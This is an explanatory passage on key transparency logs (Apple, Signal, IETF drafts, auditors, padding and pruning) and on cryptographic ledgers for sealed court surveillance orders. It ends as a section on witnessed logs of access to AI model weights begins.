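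If the operator is honest, Fortress needs almost nothing more than that. Each epoch, every phone signs the root it received, and the server forwards the signature to the user's contacts and to their contacts. Since a root commits to every key in the directory, one signature confirms all the keys the phone has checked. If Alice has to start again, she meets one friend, whose phone gives her the recent roots and her contacts' keys. Her other contacts accept her new key only after more than half of her contacts have confirmed it.

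The majority rule prevents an attacker who has stolen one friend's key from using it to get a false key accepted for Alice, then using that key to vouch for others and so spreading false keys through the network. Bob may not know any of Alice's other friends, so phones also exchange signatures with contacts of contacts. The operator could try to suppress the signatures, so the phone tells its owner to check with a contact directly if a signature fails to arrive or too many keys are waiting for confirmation.

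Kucherenko and colleagues prove that within four epochs, either all users hold the same root or somebody has public proof that the operator cheated. The proof is usually two different roots that the operator signed for the same epoch. In an earlier proposal by Yadav and colleagues, detection depended on when people in different groups happened to communicate, as it does in Apple's system.

The proof rests on six assumptions:

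- Everyone has the same number of contacts, the contacts never change, and chains of contacts connect all users.
- All phones are online in every epoch and work in step.
- Everyone starts with the correct keys for their contacts and their contacts' contacts.
- Each user also knows the usernames of those people.
- Nobody resets their key twice within five epochs.
- The attacker steals keys from at most one user in each neighbourhood, and even that user's phone keeps following the protocol.

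Kucherenko and colleagues present Fortress as a first proof that such a system is possible and say it is not ready for use. They assume 300 contacts per user, so a user could have up to 90,000 contacts of contacts. With one-minute epochs and 64 bytes per signature, the signatures alone would come to about 8 gigabytes a day, though in practice many of these contacts would overlap. The data sent to each phone would also reveal part of the social network around its owner. Using separate keys for these exchanges would hide people's main identities from one another, but not all the links between them.

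Apple already has some of what Fortress requires. A user's account key stays the same when they change phones, so only people who lose access to iCloud Keychain would have to start again. Users can also compare codes, which gives them the contact outside Apple's channels that Fortress requires.

### The missing outside auditor

Apple acknowledges that gossip and checks on phones still miss some inconsistencies, which only an outside auditor could detect. It does not list them, but the design suggests one. A phone can check that the log only grows and that particular keys are in the map, but not that the whole map matches the log. The service could put a false key for Carol in the map without logging the change, then remove it before her devices checked. An auditor that applied every logged change to its own copy of the map would get a different root from the service's.

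Auditing Apple's log would be a very large job. In 2023 the log was receiving more than two billion entries a week, or about 3,300 a second. The largest certificate logs had taken four years to reach two billion, so Apple's was growing about 200 times as fast. If each entry needed 2 kilobytes of proof, as at WhatsApp, an auditor would have to download 4 terabytes a week, ten times as much as for WhatsApp.

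Apple launched Contact Key Verification with an internal auditing service, explaining that it was still fixing bugs and learning to run the system at this scale. An internal auditor can catch software faults, and perhaps a hacker who has broken into the transparency service, but it does not protect users from Apple itself. WhatsApp has Cloudflare as an outside auditor, and Signal has three auditors, one of which Trail of Bits (2026) built and runs.

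In October 2023 Apple said it planned to share details of its public auditing strategy in 2024 and looked forward to publishing a complete technical walkthrough. It appears to have published neither. Between then and mid-July 2026, Apple published seven posts on its security research blog, including one on quantum-secure encryption for iMessage but none on key transparency. The 2026 contents of Apple's *Platform Security* guide list four pages on iMessage, none of them about Contact Key Verification. The guide's iMessage overview describes the key directory but does not mention a log or an auditor.

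## Signal's automatic key verification and the IETF drafts

Unlike Apple, Signal had outside auditors in place when it announced its key log on 11 August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) presents the feature as a complement to safety numbers, the long codes that two users can compare in person. To check Alice's key, Bob opens her profile, taps "View Safety Number" and then "Verify automatically". If the check succeeds, he sees a green tick and the words "Encryption verified". Alice's phone checks her own entries in the log in the background.

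Signal adds an entry to its log whenever someone registers, changes a phone number or username, or re-creates an account. A VRF hides the phone number or username, and a keyed hash commits to the value filed under it. Signal adapted its server from an earlier draft of the IETF's key transparency protocol. The current draft, *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), explains the method in much more detail, although Signal's version may differ in places.

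### Two trees and an agreed search

The system combines a prefix tree, which holds the entries, with a log tree. Every change produces a new version of the prefix tree, and the log tree lists these versions in chronological order. Each leaf of the log tree is a hash of a timestamp and the root of that version. Each epoch in Signal's log changes a single entry, while the IETF draft also allows batches.

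The log tree allows short append-only proofs but is slow to search, while the prefix tree is fast to search but doesn't allow short append-only proofs. An auditor can check every change to the prefix tree, but that is too much work for a phone, so the design makes Alice's and Bob's phones check the same few epochs.

Take a log with 13 epochs, numbered 0 to 12. The protocol arranges them in a search tree:

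```
                7
             /     \
          3           11
        /   \        /   \
       1     5      9     12
      / \   / \    / \
     0   2 4   6  8   10
```

Suppose the server added Alice's key in epoch 5, and Bob wants to find out when it first appeared:

1. He starts at the top, with epoch 7. The key is in that prefix tree, so the server added it in epoch 7 or earlier, and he goes left.
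2. The key is missing from epoch 3, so he goes right.
3. The key is present in epoch 5, so he goes left to see whether it was there before.
4. The key is missing from epoch 4, so it first appeared in epoch 5.

In practice the server runs the search and sends Bob's phone the proofs from these four epochs. Yen calculates that searching a log of a billion epochs would take at most 30 steps. When Alice looks up her own key, her phone checks the same four epochs, so the server cannot put a false answer in one of them without showing it to her too.

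This works less well if each search starts in the exact middle of the log, because the middle moves as the log grows. With 100 epochs, Bob would start at number 50. If Alice searched when there were 110, she would start at 55 and might never look at 50. McMillion and Linker therefore start a search of n epochs at number

2^⌊log₂ n⌋ − 1,

which is 31 for any log of 32 to 63 epochs. Once the example log has grown to 50 epochs, the search for Alice's key goes through 31, 15, 7, 3, 5 and 4. Only 31 and 15 are new, and Alice's phone can check them after the log reaches them.

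### Finding the latest key

Alice may have had several keys, so the IETF protocol gives each version its own label, as SEEMless does, but numbers them from zero ("Alice 0", "Alice 1" and so on). To prove which version is the latest, the server looks up versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, each one less than a power of two, until it reaches one that does not exist. It then searches between that version and the last one it found. If Alice's latest key is version 6, Bob's phone receives proof that versions 0, 1 and 3 are present, that 7 is absent, and that 5 and 6 are present.

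McMillion and Linker call this series of lookups a binary ladder. It leaves only one possible answer, so, as in OPTIKS, the server cannot present an old version as the latest, and it cannot present a false version 7 without adding it to the tree, where Alice's phone also looks. The ladder needs six proofs in this example, and OPTIKS would need eight. For someone on version 900, the ladder takes 20 lookups and OPTIKS more than 900.

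Phones need ladders from only some epochs. About once per monitoring window, a period the operator chooses, the protocol designates one epoch as a checkpoint (a "distinguished log entry" in the draft). Alice's phone examines every checkpoint, and Bob's search starts at the most recent one. Suppose the latest checkpoint in the log of 13 epochs is epoch 11, and Alice's latest key is version 2. Bob's phone receives four lookups from epoch 11, for versions 0, 1, 3 and 2. From epoch 12 it needs only one more, to show that version 3 is still absent.

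Now suppose the server adds a false "Alice 3" in epoch 12, gives it to Bob, and deletes it in epoch 13. Alice's phone may never examine epoch 12, which is not a checkpoint. If the log has no auditor, Bob's phone has to remember what it saw in epoch 12 and check later. Once the log has 16 epochs, number 15 becomes the top of the search tree and a checkpoint. Bob's phone then asks for proof that version 3 is present in epochs 13 and 15, the later epochs on the path from 12 to the top. The server cannot provide this proof if it has deleted the false key, and if it has kept the key instead, Alice's phone finds it in epoch 15.

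With an honest auditor, Bob's phone can skip this step. The auditor refuses to sign if the server deletes an entry that has not yet appeared in a checkpoint.

With Signal, Bob still has to check Alice's key more than once. Yen explains that a server could add a false key for Alice and restore the real one before her phone next checked. Bob would have to look her up again to notice the change, but Signal's app checks a contact only when the user taps the button, and few people are likely to do that regularly. The IETF protocol relies less on Bob, because Alice's phone has to examine every new version of her key in order and would find the false one.

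### Lookups without a login

Signal's app looks up keys without logging in, so requests are not tied to an account. Otherwise the server could record who checks whose key. The server may still see the IP address that a request comes from.

Anonymous requests also make a split view harder to maintain, because the server cannot tell which branch to show each user. McMillion warns that small details can identify a user even without a login, such as the size of the log when the user last saw it, or a request sent just after a logged-in one. A disadvantage of anonymous requests is that the server cannot limit lookups per account.

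McMillion also describes how Bob can avoid the lookup. Alice requests the proof for her own key and includes it in the encrypted part of her message. Bob's phone checks the proof without contacting the server, and accepts it only if it is based on a recent checkpoint. The server therefore receives no request from Bob that would connect him to Alice.

### Three auditors and a seven-day limit

Signal's app currently requires signatures from three auditors. Trail of Bits, a security firm, says it runs one, Cloudflare runs another, and Signal runs the third. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* counts only the two outside auditors. Trail of Bits keeps its own copy of the tree, updates it with each new entry, and periodically signs the root. It has committed to signing only one consistent history.

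The app accepts a log if each of the three auditors has signed an epoch in its history within the last seven days, even if none has signed the newest one. Suppose they all sign at noon on Monday, and at 12:05 the server moves Bob to a separate branch with a false key for Alice. His phone accepts the branch because it extends the root from noon. The auditors continue to sign the main log but not Bob's branch, so by noon the next Monday his latest valid signatures are a week old and his phone starts to show a warning. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before a warning appeared, and could read Bob's messages to Alice during that time.

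A shorter limit would reduce this exposure but make the check less reliable. All three signatures are required, so if one auditor is down for longer than the limit, the check fails for everyone.

The same requirement means that all three auditors would have to collude to keep a split view going. For logs with several auditors, McMillion requires signatures from only a majority. If two signatures out of three were enough, a single dishonest auditor could keep a split going by signing both roots. If Signal were the attacker, its own auditor would offer no protection, but either Cloudflare or Trail of Bits could still stop the attack by refusing to sign.

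The Next Web points out that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal, which makes the second outside auditor more important. Trail of Bits wrote its own program from the specification, even though Signal publishes a reference implementation. Cloudflare's program uses a method from Meta's AKD library to check that the log only grows. Because the auditors' programs differ, a bug in one is less likely to make all three auditors sign a faulty tree. Trail of Bits receives no payment for the work and says it will update its public account of the project if it resets its auditor or replaces its signing key.

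Bob's phone could lose the evidence of a split view before the week is over. It stores the branch it has seen and rejects any log that does not extend it, but reinstalling the app may erase this record. McMillion recommends that auditors' time limit be much shorter than the usual time between such losses. People reinstall a messenger far less often than once a week, so Signal's limit is probably short enough in ordinary use. However, an operator might also cause the loss deliberately by logging a user out and making them register again.

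### When the check is unavailable

The checks by users and auditors together give less assurance than comparing safety numbers, although Yen writes that they give the same. When Alice and Bob compare safety numbers, they discover a false key immediately and do not have to trust anyone else. The automatic check may take a week or longer to expose one, and it depends on at least one honest auditor and on Alice's phone. In explaining the system, Yen promises only that users will eventually detect tampering. People who do not want to rely on the auditors can switch the feature off and continue to compare numbers.

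The check also requires Bob's phone to have Alice's phone number. Signal hides numbers by default, so he may not have it if they connected by username. If Alice changes her number, the check stops working until Bob's phone has the new one, even though her encryption key stays the same.

Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* gives further reasons why the check might be unavailable, including a wrong clock. It tells users that a missing or changing status does not indicate a compromised chat. But an attack can produce a similar message. Trail of Bits reports that if Alice's phone finds an unexpected key in the log, the app displays "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device." The mild wording reduces the harm from false alarms, which worried the engineers Melara spoke to, but Alice could easily mistake a genuine alarm for a minor fault and ignore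 it.

Even a successful check shows only that Bob has the same key for Alice's number as everyone else. If an attacker takes over her account, the log will correctly record the attacker's key. Yen advises users to follow up in another way when a contact's safety number changes.

### Three ways to run a log

The IETF is preparing two drafts on key transparency. Version 11 of McMillion's architecture draft, dated 1 November 2026, was on the agenda of the IETF's steering group for 3 December and had enough support to pass. The IETF intends to publish it as an informational document, not a standard. The protocol draft by McMillion and Linker is meant to become a standard, but version 6, dated 2 November, was still with the working group.

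The architecture allows an operator to run its log in three ways:

| Mode | Who runs the log | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Contact monitoring | The operator alone | Everyone who looks up a very recent key checks it again later, and users compare roots |
| Third-party auditing | The operator, while an auditor checks each change and signs roots | The operator and the auditor do not collude |
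| Third-party management | An outside manager, while the operator controls access and signs new entries | The operator and the manager do not collude |

Contact monitoring does not require users to trust any company, but their phones have to do more work. They must store recent lookups and regularly compare roots, either over an anonymous channel or by gossip with other phones.

Signal uses third-party auditing. The operator passes the auditor's signatures on to users, so the auditor never deals with them directly. A new auditor can start at any point in the log without processing the whole history, and phones check that it started early enough to cover their request. Users of an audited log can also have their phones behave as if there were no auditor, which would help them detect collusion between the auditor and the operator.

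Under third-party management, the manager cannot invent a key for Alice because it does not have the operator's signature. If the operator signs a false key, an honest manager publishes it where Alice's phone will find it. The operator must never sign two different values for the same version, and needs a way to detect split views by the manager. McMillion recommends this mode for applications that cannot store data reliably on the user's device, such as web pages.

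All three modes assume that the user's app performs its checks correctly. The operator usually supplies the app, and it could send one person a version that skips the checks or accepts a false auditor's signature. McMillion suggests a public log of software releases, with devices refusing to install any version not in it. The operator could then give Bob a special version only by publishing it in the log, where others could see it.

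### What each party can see

Ordinary users learn the least. A user such as Bob learns whether a label exists only if the server gives him a valid proof for it, and he sees a value only with a proof for that exact version. An operator can, for example, let only a user's contacts look up that user's key. If Alice later removes Bob from her contacts, the operator can refuse his requests, and he cannot tell whether she has changed her key since then.

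The operator must never refuse to let Alice check her own label. Under contact monitoring, it must also let Bob finish checking a key he has already looked up, even if he may no longer make new lookups. McMillion notes that users cannot distinguish a refusal from an attempt to hide a false key.

Auditors see more than users because they process every change. For each epoch, the operator sends an auditor the time in milliseconds, the positions and commitments of all the entries it added or removed, and a proof from the previous prefix tree. If a removal causes other entries to move up a level, the operator lists those too. The auditor then does the following:

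1. It checks that the time is not earlier than that of the previous epoch.
2. It checks that the position of each added entry was empty, unless the same update also removes the entry that was there.
3. It checks that each removed entry existed and had already appeared in a checkpoint.
4. It recomputes the old root of the prefix tree and compares it with its own record.
5. It computes the new roots of both trees, and can then sign the root of the log tree.

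According to McMillion, a manager generally learns everything the operator knows, while an auditor learns the total number of changes, their order and roughly when each one happened. The auditor does not see any label or value, and cannot tell whether a change was real or fake, or whether it created a new label or updated an existing one.

| | Auditor | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Yes | Yes |
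| Order and approximate time of each change | Yes | Yes |
| Labels and values | No | Yes |
| Whether a change is a new label or an update | No | Yes |
| Which changes belong to the same person | No | Yes |
| How often users look up a particular label | No | Yes |

Auditors of SEEMless can also count key changes separately from new users' first keys, because it records replaced keys in a "stale" tree. The IETF design has no such tree, so its auditors can't distinguish a user's fifth key from a new user's first.

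Grouping additions into batches hides slightly more from auditors. The protocol lists the additions in each epoch by position, so an auditor cannot tell the order in which they arrived. If 50 people register during a one-minute epoch, the auditor learns only that there were 50 additions in that minute. In Signal's log, each epoch changes one entry, so auditors see the exact order of all the changes.

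These limits apply to an auditor that has only the updates. The leak that absence proofs caused in SEEMless remains, because a binary ladder always includes the version after the latest. An auditor that can also look Alice up therefore learns where her next key will go and can see when she changes her key.

### Padding to a constant rate

An operator may also want to hide how many users it has, how fast that number is growing and how often people change their keys. McMillion describes two ways to do this with fake entries, an idea CONIKS introduced with its dummy users. The operator can add many fake entries when it sets up the log, so outsiders cannot work out how many users it started with. It can then mix more fake entries with the real ones, so the log appears to grow at a constant rate.

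Suppose a messenger has 20 real changes a second on average and 100 at the busiest times. If it pads the log to a constant 100 entries a second, the auditor sees the same rate at all times. If it pads to only 50, the auditor can still see when activity exceeds that level and by how much. The operator could delay the extra changes, but the IETF protocol adds new keys to the log immediately and has no provisional promise like Apple's, so some people would have to wait for their new keys to take effect. For complete protection, the constant rate therefore has to be at least as high as the highest rate of real changes the operator expects.

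In this example, 80% of the entries would be fake. They would also take up space in the tree's history, which the server keeps so it can answer queries about older versions. In a tree of 100 million entries, adding one entry changes about 27 hashes on the path to the root, or 864 bytes. If the server stored these hashes for every addition, it would need about 7.5 gigabytes a day at 100 entries a second, compared with 1.5 gigabytes without padding. Over a year, the difference would exceed 2 terabytes. Adding entries in batches would reduce both figures, because the entries in a batch share the hashes near the root. The auditors would also have five times as many entries to check.

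Yen does not mention padding in her description of Signal's log. If Signal does not pad the log, its auditors can see how many people register or change their details each hour.

### Pruning and erasure

The operator needs a way to delete old data, which McMillion calls pruning, because a log that receives many fake entries will otherwise eventually become too large. The operator can set a maximum lifetime for epochs, which must be longer than the monitoring window. Once an epoch passes its maximum lifetime, phones no longer ask for lookups in its prefix tree, and a search that reaches it moves on to a later epoch without a proof.

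The operator can then delete all expired versions of the prefix tree. From the expired part of the log tree, it needs to keep only a few hashes and timestamps, whose number grows with the logarithm of the log's length. With a lifetime of 90 days, the messenger in the example would store about 670 gigabytes of tree history, however long it had been running. The latest version of each label never expires, so Alice's current key remains available even if she has not changed it for ten years.

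Pruning gives people a deadline for checking their keys. If Alice's phone is offline for longer than the maximum lifetime, a false key that the server added and replaced during that time may have expired before the phone reconnects. Parakeet's users face the same problem when the server deletes entries.

Pruning could also undo padding. An auditor sees which entries the operator removes from the current prefix tree. If the operator removed every fake entry after a year but kept everyone's current key, the auditor could count the remaining entries more than a year old and estimate the number of long-standing users. To avoid this, the operator has to keep some fake entries as long as real ones, which takes more storage.

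Privacy laws in some countries give people the right to have a company delete their personal data, which might seem incompatible with a log that can only grow. McMillion's answer is that the tree contains only VRF outputs and commitments, and the operator stores the personal data separately. In the IETF protocol, the commitment to a value is

C = HMAC(K, r || label || version || value),

where HMAC is a standard way to build a keyed hash. The key K is a fixed string that anyone can read in the specification, so it does not hide anything. The value stays hidden because of r, a random string of 16 bytes, which is the opening of the commitment. If Alice asks the operator to erase her data, it deletes r and the value. C stays in the tree, and every proof that depends on it still works, but without r nobody can use C to confirm a guess about the value.

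This works only if the deleted string can't be recovered. McMillion and Linker allow an operator to derive the strings from a secret key instead of generating them at random, but they recommend that the operator still be able to delete each one beyond recovery. If a single permanent key produced all the strings, deleting Alice's would achieve little, because anyone with the key could recreate it.

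Labels take longer to erase. The operator can remove Alice's VRF outputs from the current prefix tree immediately, but older versions of the tree still contain them, and phones may need those versions for their checks. The outputs disappear from the operator's log only when every epoch that contains them has passed its maximum lifetime. A log without a maximum lifetime would keep them indefinitely. An auditor may also have saved copies, and a thief with the VRF key could use those to tell that Alice had once been a user.

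## Sealed court orders: public commitments to secret acts

Alice's phone can detect a false key by comparing it with her real ones. But some records concern people who are not allowed to know that the records exist. In 2018, for example, the US Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for communications data on two members of Congress, and non-disclosure orders kept this secret until 2021 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Digital Sneak and Peek*, 2026). A log of such acts has no label owner who could dispute a false entry.

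*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public ledger for court orders under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which lets US law enforcement agencies demand users' data from technology companies. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US agencies, concerning 57,392 accounts. The judge often seals the order, hiding it from the public for a time, and forbids the company to tell the user, because a suspect who knew of the surveillance could change her behaviour.

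The design builds on a proposal by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests. He found that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Appeals are also rare because the target does not know about the order, companies save money by cooperating, and agencies worry that losing would set a precedent. Smith wanted courts to publish a cover sheet for each order, with details such as the type of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues use cryptography to let the public check more than the cover sheets would allow, while courts reveal less about each order.

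A log can still rely on label owners to check their own entries if they are allowed to know about the records. *VAMS* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) attaches tags to log entries so that people can find the entries about themselves but not those about others. The system's announcement, *Improving the auditability of access to data requests*, gives its intended uses as police access to communication records and healthcare workers' access to medical data. During an investigation, however, a suspect could use the same search to find out that the police were watching her.

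### One order, from issue to unsealing

Suppose an agency wants three months of emails from a suspect's account. Under Frankle and colleagues' design, the case would go through these steps:

1. The agency asks a judge for an order. Nobody posts anything yet.
2. The judge approves the request and posts a commitment to the order, along with the date on which the seal expires. The sealed order that she gives the agency includes the random string behind the commitment.
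3. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request agrees with the order. It then sends the request to the company.
4. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request matches the agency's commitment. It hands over the emails and posts a commitment to them, with a proof that they agree with the order.
5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment. She publishes the order and the random string, and the public checks them against the ledger.

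The commitment is binding, so the judge cannot later substitute a narrower order. If she forgets to unseal the order, the date on the ledger shows that it is overdue. Once the order is unsealed, the suspect can read it and object, but only after the surveillance has taken place. The ledger does not notify the suspect, and the agency and the company may never open their own commitments.

Frankle and colleagues assume that judges will post their orders but may forget when to unseal them. They also assume that agencies and companies may cheat, and that members of the public may be criminals looking for signs of surveillance. One of their examples is a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, he could not have linked his requests to a judge's commitment, because no judge had approved them.

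### Proving that a request fits a hidden order

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The VRF proof is a simple example, because it does not disclose the operator's secret key. Frankle and colleagues use SNARKs, which are short proofs that can cover almost any statement a computer can check. Goldwasser, one of the colleagues, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Her earlier paper with Park, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, suggested using them to oversee courts that apply secret laws.

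Take the statement "the data handed over stayed within what the order allowed". The public sees two commitments, one to the order and one to the data. The company proves that it knows an order, a set of emails and two random strings for which all of the following are true:

- The order and its random string produce the first commitment.
- The emails and their random string produce the second.
- Every email comes from the account named in the order.
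- Every email falls within the dates the order allows.

The public learns that all four conditions hold, but not whose account it is, what the dates are or what the emails contain. If the company commits to a fourth month of emails, it cannot produce a valid proof.

Frankle and colleagues programmed simpler statements than this one, about messages of up to 1,232 bytes, such as an email address. The verification key in the table is a public file, and anyone who wants to check proofs of that type needs it.

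| What the agency proves | Verification key | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|
| It knows what is in its own commitment | 10.6 kilobytes | A few milliseconds |
| Its request names the same account as a particular order | 20.8 kilobytes | A few milliseconds |
| Its request names the same account as one of 100 orders | 1.0 megabyte | 40 milliseconds |
| Its request names the same account as one of 1,000 orders | 10.2 megabytes | 338 milliseconds |

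Each proof is 287 bytes long. Creating one required a separate file of up to hundreds of megabytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes on a 16-core computer, which is fast enough for a legal process that often takes hours or days.

The agency can choose how much to reveal. If it links its request to a particular order, the public can see which judge approved the surveillance and when. If it shows only that the request is linked to one of 1,000 orders, those details stay hidden, but nobody can tell whether one order was the basis for a single request or for fifty.

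Matching accounts is also a much weaker test than the four conditions above. If the order covers three months of emails and the agency asks for ten years, the proof still succeeds because the address is the same. Frankle and colleagues suggest replacing "equal to" with other comparisons, such as "less than", which could cover dates, but they did not test any of these.

The proofs also depend on a one-time setup for each type of statement. Anyone who knows the random numbers used in it could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the Administrative Office of the US Courts, generate the numbers together. The setup is safe if at least one of them acts honestly and destroys its share. People who distrust the whole government would still have to trust one of these institutions.

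### Adding up secrets from 900 judges

The public might also want to know how many orders the courts issue, or how many judges have ordered data from Google more than ten times. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate such a figure from their private data without showing the data to one another.

To see how it works for a sum, suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 12, and three higher courts do the calculation. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds:

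| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| Second judge | 30 | 45 | 37 | 12 |
| Sum of both | 82 | 26 | 11 | 19 |

Each court adds the shares it received and announces the sum. Together, the three sums give the correct total of 19, but no court learns either judge's number. Even two courts that pooled their shares could not work out a judge's number, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99.

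The federal system has about 900 judges, and getting them all online at once would be difficult, so Frankle and colleagues divide the work according to the court hierarchy. Each judge sends one share of their numbers to each of the 12 regional appeals courts and can then go offline while the appeals courts' servers do the remaining computation. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 servers is secure.

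Adding up figures from 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when all of them took part directly. With the hierarchy, the appeals courts' part of the work took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Counting how many judges' figures exceed a threshold requires several rounds of messages and took much longer. The hierarchical version handled almost 250 judges in about the time the direct version needed for 35, but the large tests still ran for tens of minutes. All the simulated courts ran on one computer, so the times exclude real network delays. Even so, they are short for reports that come out once or twice a year.

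The calculation keeps the judges' numbers secret, but the design includes no proof that they match the orders on the ledger. It relies on the courts to enter the numbers honestly, although outsiders could compare the reported total with the number of commitments.

### What a careful criminal could learn

The ledger hides each order's contents but not its existence. The basic version lets the public see when a judge issued an order, when its seal expires, and how quickly the agency and the company acted on it. In an area with little crime, knowing that the local judge had approved surveillance might be enough to alert a gang.

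Frankle and colleagues suggest several ways to reveal less:

- The judge can leave out everything on the cover sheet except the date on which the seal expires.
- An appeals court can post on behalf of all the judges in its region, or a judge can use a group signature, which shows only that some judge in the group signed.
- The agency can link its request to a large set of recent orders.
- Everyone can pad their messages to the same length, because the proofs otherwise reveal how long the messages are.
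- The courts can publish statistics by type of crime or by company, so that they do not expose individual districts. They should also avoid publishing too often, since outsiders could combine frequent figures with the timing of particular orders.

A court could hide how many orders it issues by posting commitments to blank orders, like the fake entries in CONIKS and the IETF drafts, though Frankle and colleagues do not propose this. Opening the commitments later would show which orders were blank, but by then the investigations might be over. Agencies and companies would have to post matching fake requests and responses, or the blank orders would stand out.

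For very sensitive cases, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments whose contents stay hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. The hash commitments they tested do not meet this standard, but they are safe against any realistic computer.

### When the records agree but are false

As with any log, the proofs show only that the records agree with one another, not that they are true or complete. A company could hand over ten years of emails, commit to only three months of them, and still produce a valid proof. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023) suggests that parties who do not collude could check one another's records.

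An order involves at least three parties, so it is harder to falsify than a record that one institution keeps alone:

| What goes wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|
| The agency sends the company a different request from the one it committed to | The company |
| The company hands over more data than it committed to | The agency |
| The judge signs an order but does not post it | The agency, which cannot link its request to the ledger |
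| The agency and the company post nothing, or agree on a false record | Nobody, unless the data later appears in court |

Frankle and colleagues argue that a party who notices a problem has a reason to report it, to avoid looking negligent or complicit. They acknowledge that the argument is informal, and it is hard to reconcile with Smith's observation that companies prefer to cooperate with the police. An agency that receives too much data has even less reason to complain.

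Frankle and colleagues rely on the courts to guard against collusion between the agency and the company. A judge should refuse evidence unless the ledger contains the right entries. Similarly, in Certificate Transparency, browsers can reject certificates that are not in a log. But browsers check certificates every day, whereas MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* notes that many surveillance orders never lead to charges. In those cases no judge would see the evidence, and missing entries could go unnoticed.

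Hicks also objects that zero-knowledge proofs can give an institution control over what outsiders find out, because auditors usually cannot explore the data and can check only the statements the institution offers. In Frankle and colleagues' design, members of the public can ask an agency for further proofs, and a judge decides if the agency refuses, but the public still has to know what to ask for.

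### SAMPL: an inspector in the middle

Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2019), in *SAMPL*, doubt that agencies and companies would report each other. They cite a Justice Department investigation which found that phone company employees had given the FBI records in response to only verbal and email requests, believing the requests concerned major counterterrorism cases. Their system therefore sends every request and response through an independent "enforcer". For this role they suggest the Justice Department's inspector general, who already audits the FBI, but only after the event.

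The enforcer has to check the data without reading it or learning whose it is, so the user and the company prepare before any surveillance begins. The user's device encrypts each email with a key shared with the company, leaving the date readable. The company collects the encrypted emails into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and the user signs the root of each tree under a pseudonym. A zero-knowledge proof links the pseudonym to an anonymous identity that the company keeps on file.

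If a judge later approves surveillance, the enforcer sees only the anonymous identity and the permitted dates. It compares these with the agency's request and, if they match, passes the request to the company. The company replies with encrypted emails, their inclusion proofs and the signed roots. The enforcer checks that the emails are from the right account and period, then forwards them to the agency, which gets the decryption key from the company.

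The user's earlier signatures partly replace the check that she cannot make during the investigation. The company cannot add a false email, because that email would not be in any tree she had signed. In tests on desktop computers, the main cryptographic checks took about ten seconds for 30 users and 50 days of email. However, users would have to sign their emails in batches, which ordinary email services do not require.

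Panwar and colleagues also object that the 2018 proofs show only that an agency knows what the order says, not that it is complying. This is too harsh, because the proofs also show that the request names an account a judge approved. But Panwar and colleagues are right that nobody in the earlier system inspects the data the company sends. In SAMPL the enforcer inspects it, provided that the agency and the company use the official channel. They concede that the agency and the company could still exchange data privately, and they assume that the enforcer is honest.

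SAMPL can also cover national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge. The law does not allow the FBI to use these letters to obtain the contents of messages, so the enforcer could confirm that a letter covers only information such as times and network addresses. It could not tell whether national security was really at stake.

The published design appears to have a serious leak. The agency posts a plain hash of its request, which is made up of the order as it appears on the ledger, the dates, the user's anonymous identity and the company's name. A suspect knows her own anonymous identity and her email provider, so she only has to guess the dates. If these are whole days within one year, there are about 67,000 possible periods, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. If one matched, she would know she was under surveillance. Hashing the request together with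 a secret random string, as in a commitment, would fix this.

### No known use by a court

In August 2018 MIT News reported that Frankle and colleagues were exploring a prototype with federal judges, and that Judge Smith hoped court administrators would embrace the idea. No court appears to have adopted their system or SAMPL, although SAMPL's design is patented in the US as *Scalable auditability of monitoring process using public ledgers*.

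People have instead tried to open these records through the courts and Congress. After the journalist Jason Leopold won an appeal in Washington, a district court ordered the government to begin unsealing surveillance records with names and phone numbers removed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In July 2025 the appeals court in Washington demanded better reasons for non-disclosure orders, but in February 2026 it made clear that the records behind them may stay sealed (Rosen and Sujeeth, 2026, *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*).

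*Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, reports that the government still does not have to notify most people whose data it obtains, and that there are no official statistics on the most common methods. The bill it describes aims to ensure that people eventually learn of the surveillance. A summary from Wyden's office adds that courts would have to follow docketing and publication rules even for sealed orders, and that anyone could challenge a seal, with the government paying the costs if the challenge succeeded.

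## A log of access to AI model weights: what it would record and what a witness could check

An AI developer controls its model weights, the computers that store them and the log of who used them, and an employee can copy the weights without involving anyone outside the company. By contrast, a court order for someone's emails involves a judge, an agency and a company, and each may notice if another keeps a false record. A witness would be an outsider that checks and signs each new root of the developer's log without reading the entries, so the developer could not secretly rewrite the log after a theft.

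Developers can also protect their logs internally. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logging, storage that nobody can overwrite, and approval by several people for important changes. These measures can stop an intruder or a single employee from editing the log. But the paper warns that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Executives who controlled every copy of the log could replace them all with a false one, but they could not take back a root that a witness had already signed and stored elsewhere.

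### What an access record would contain

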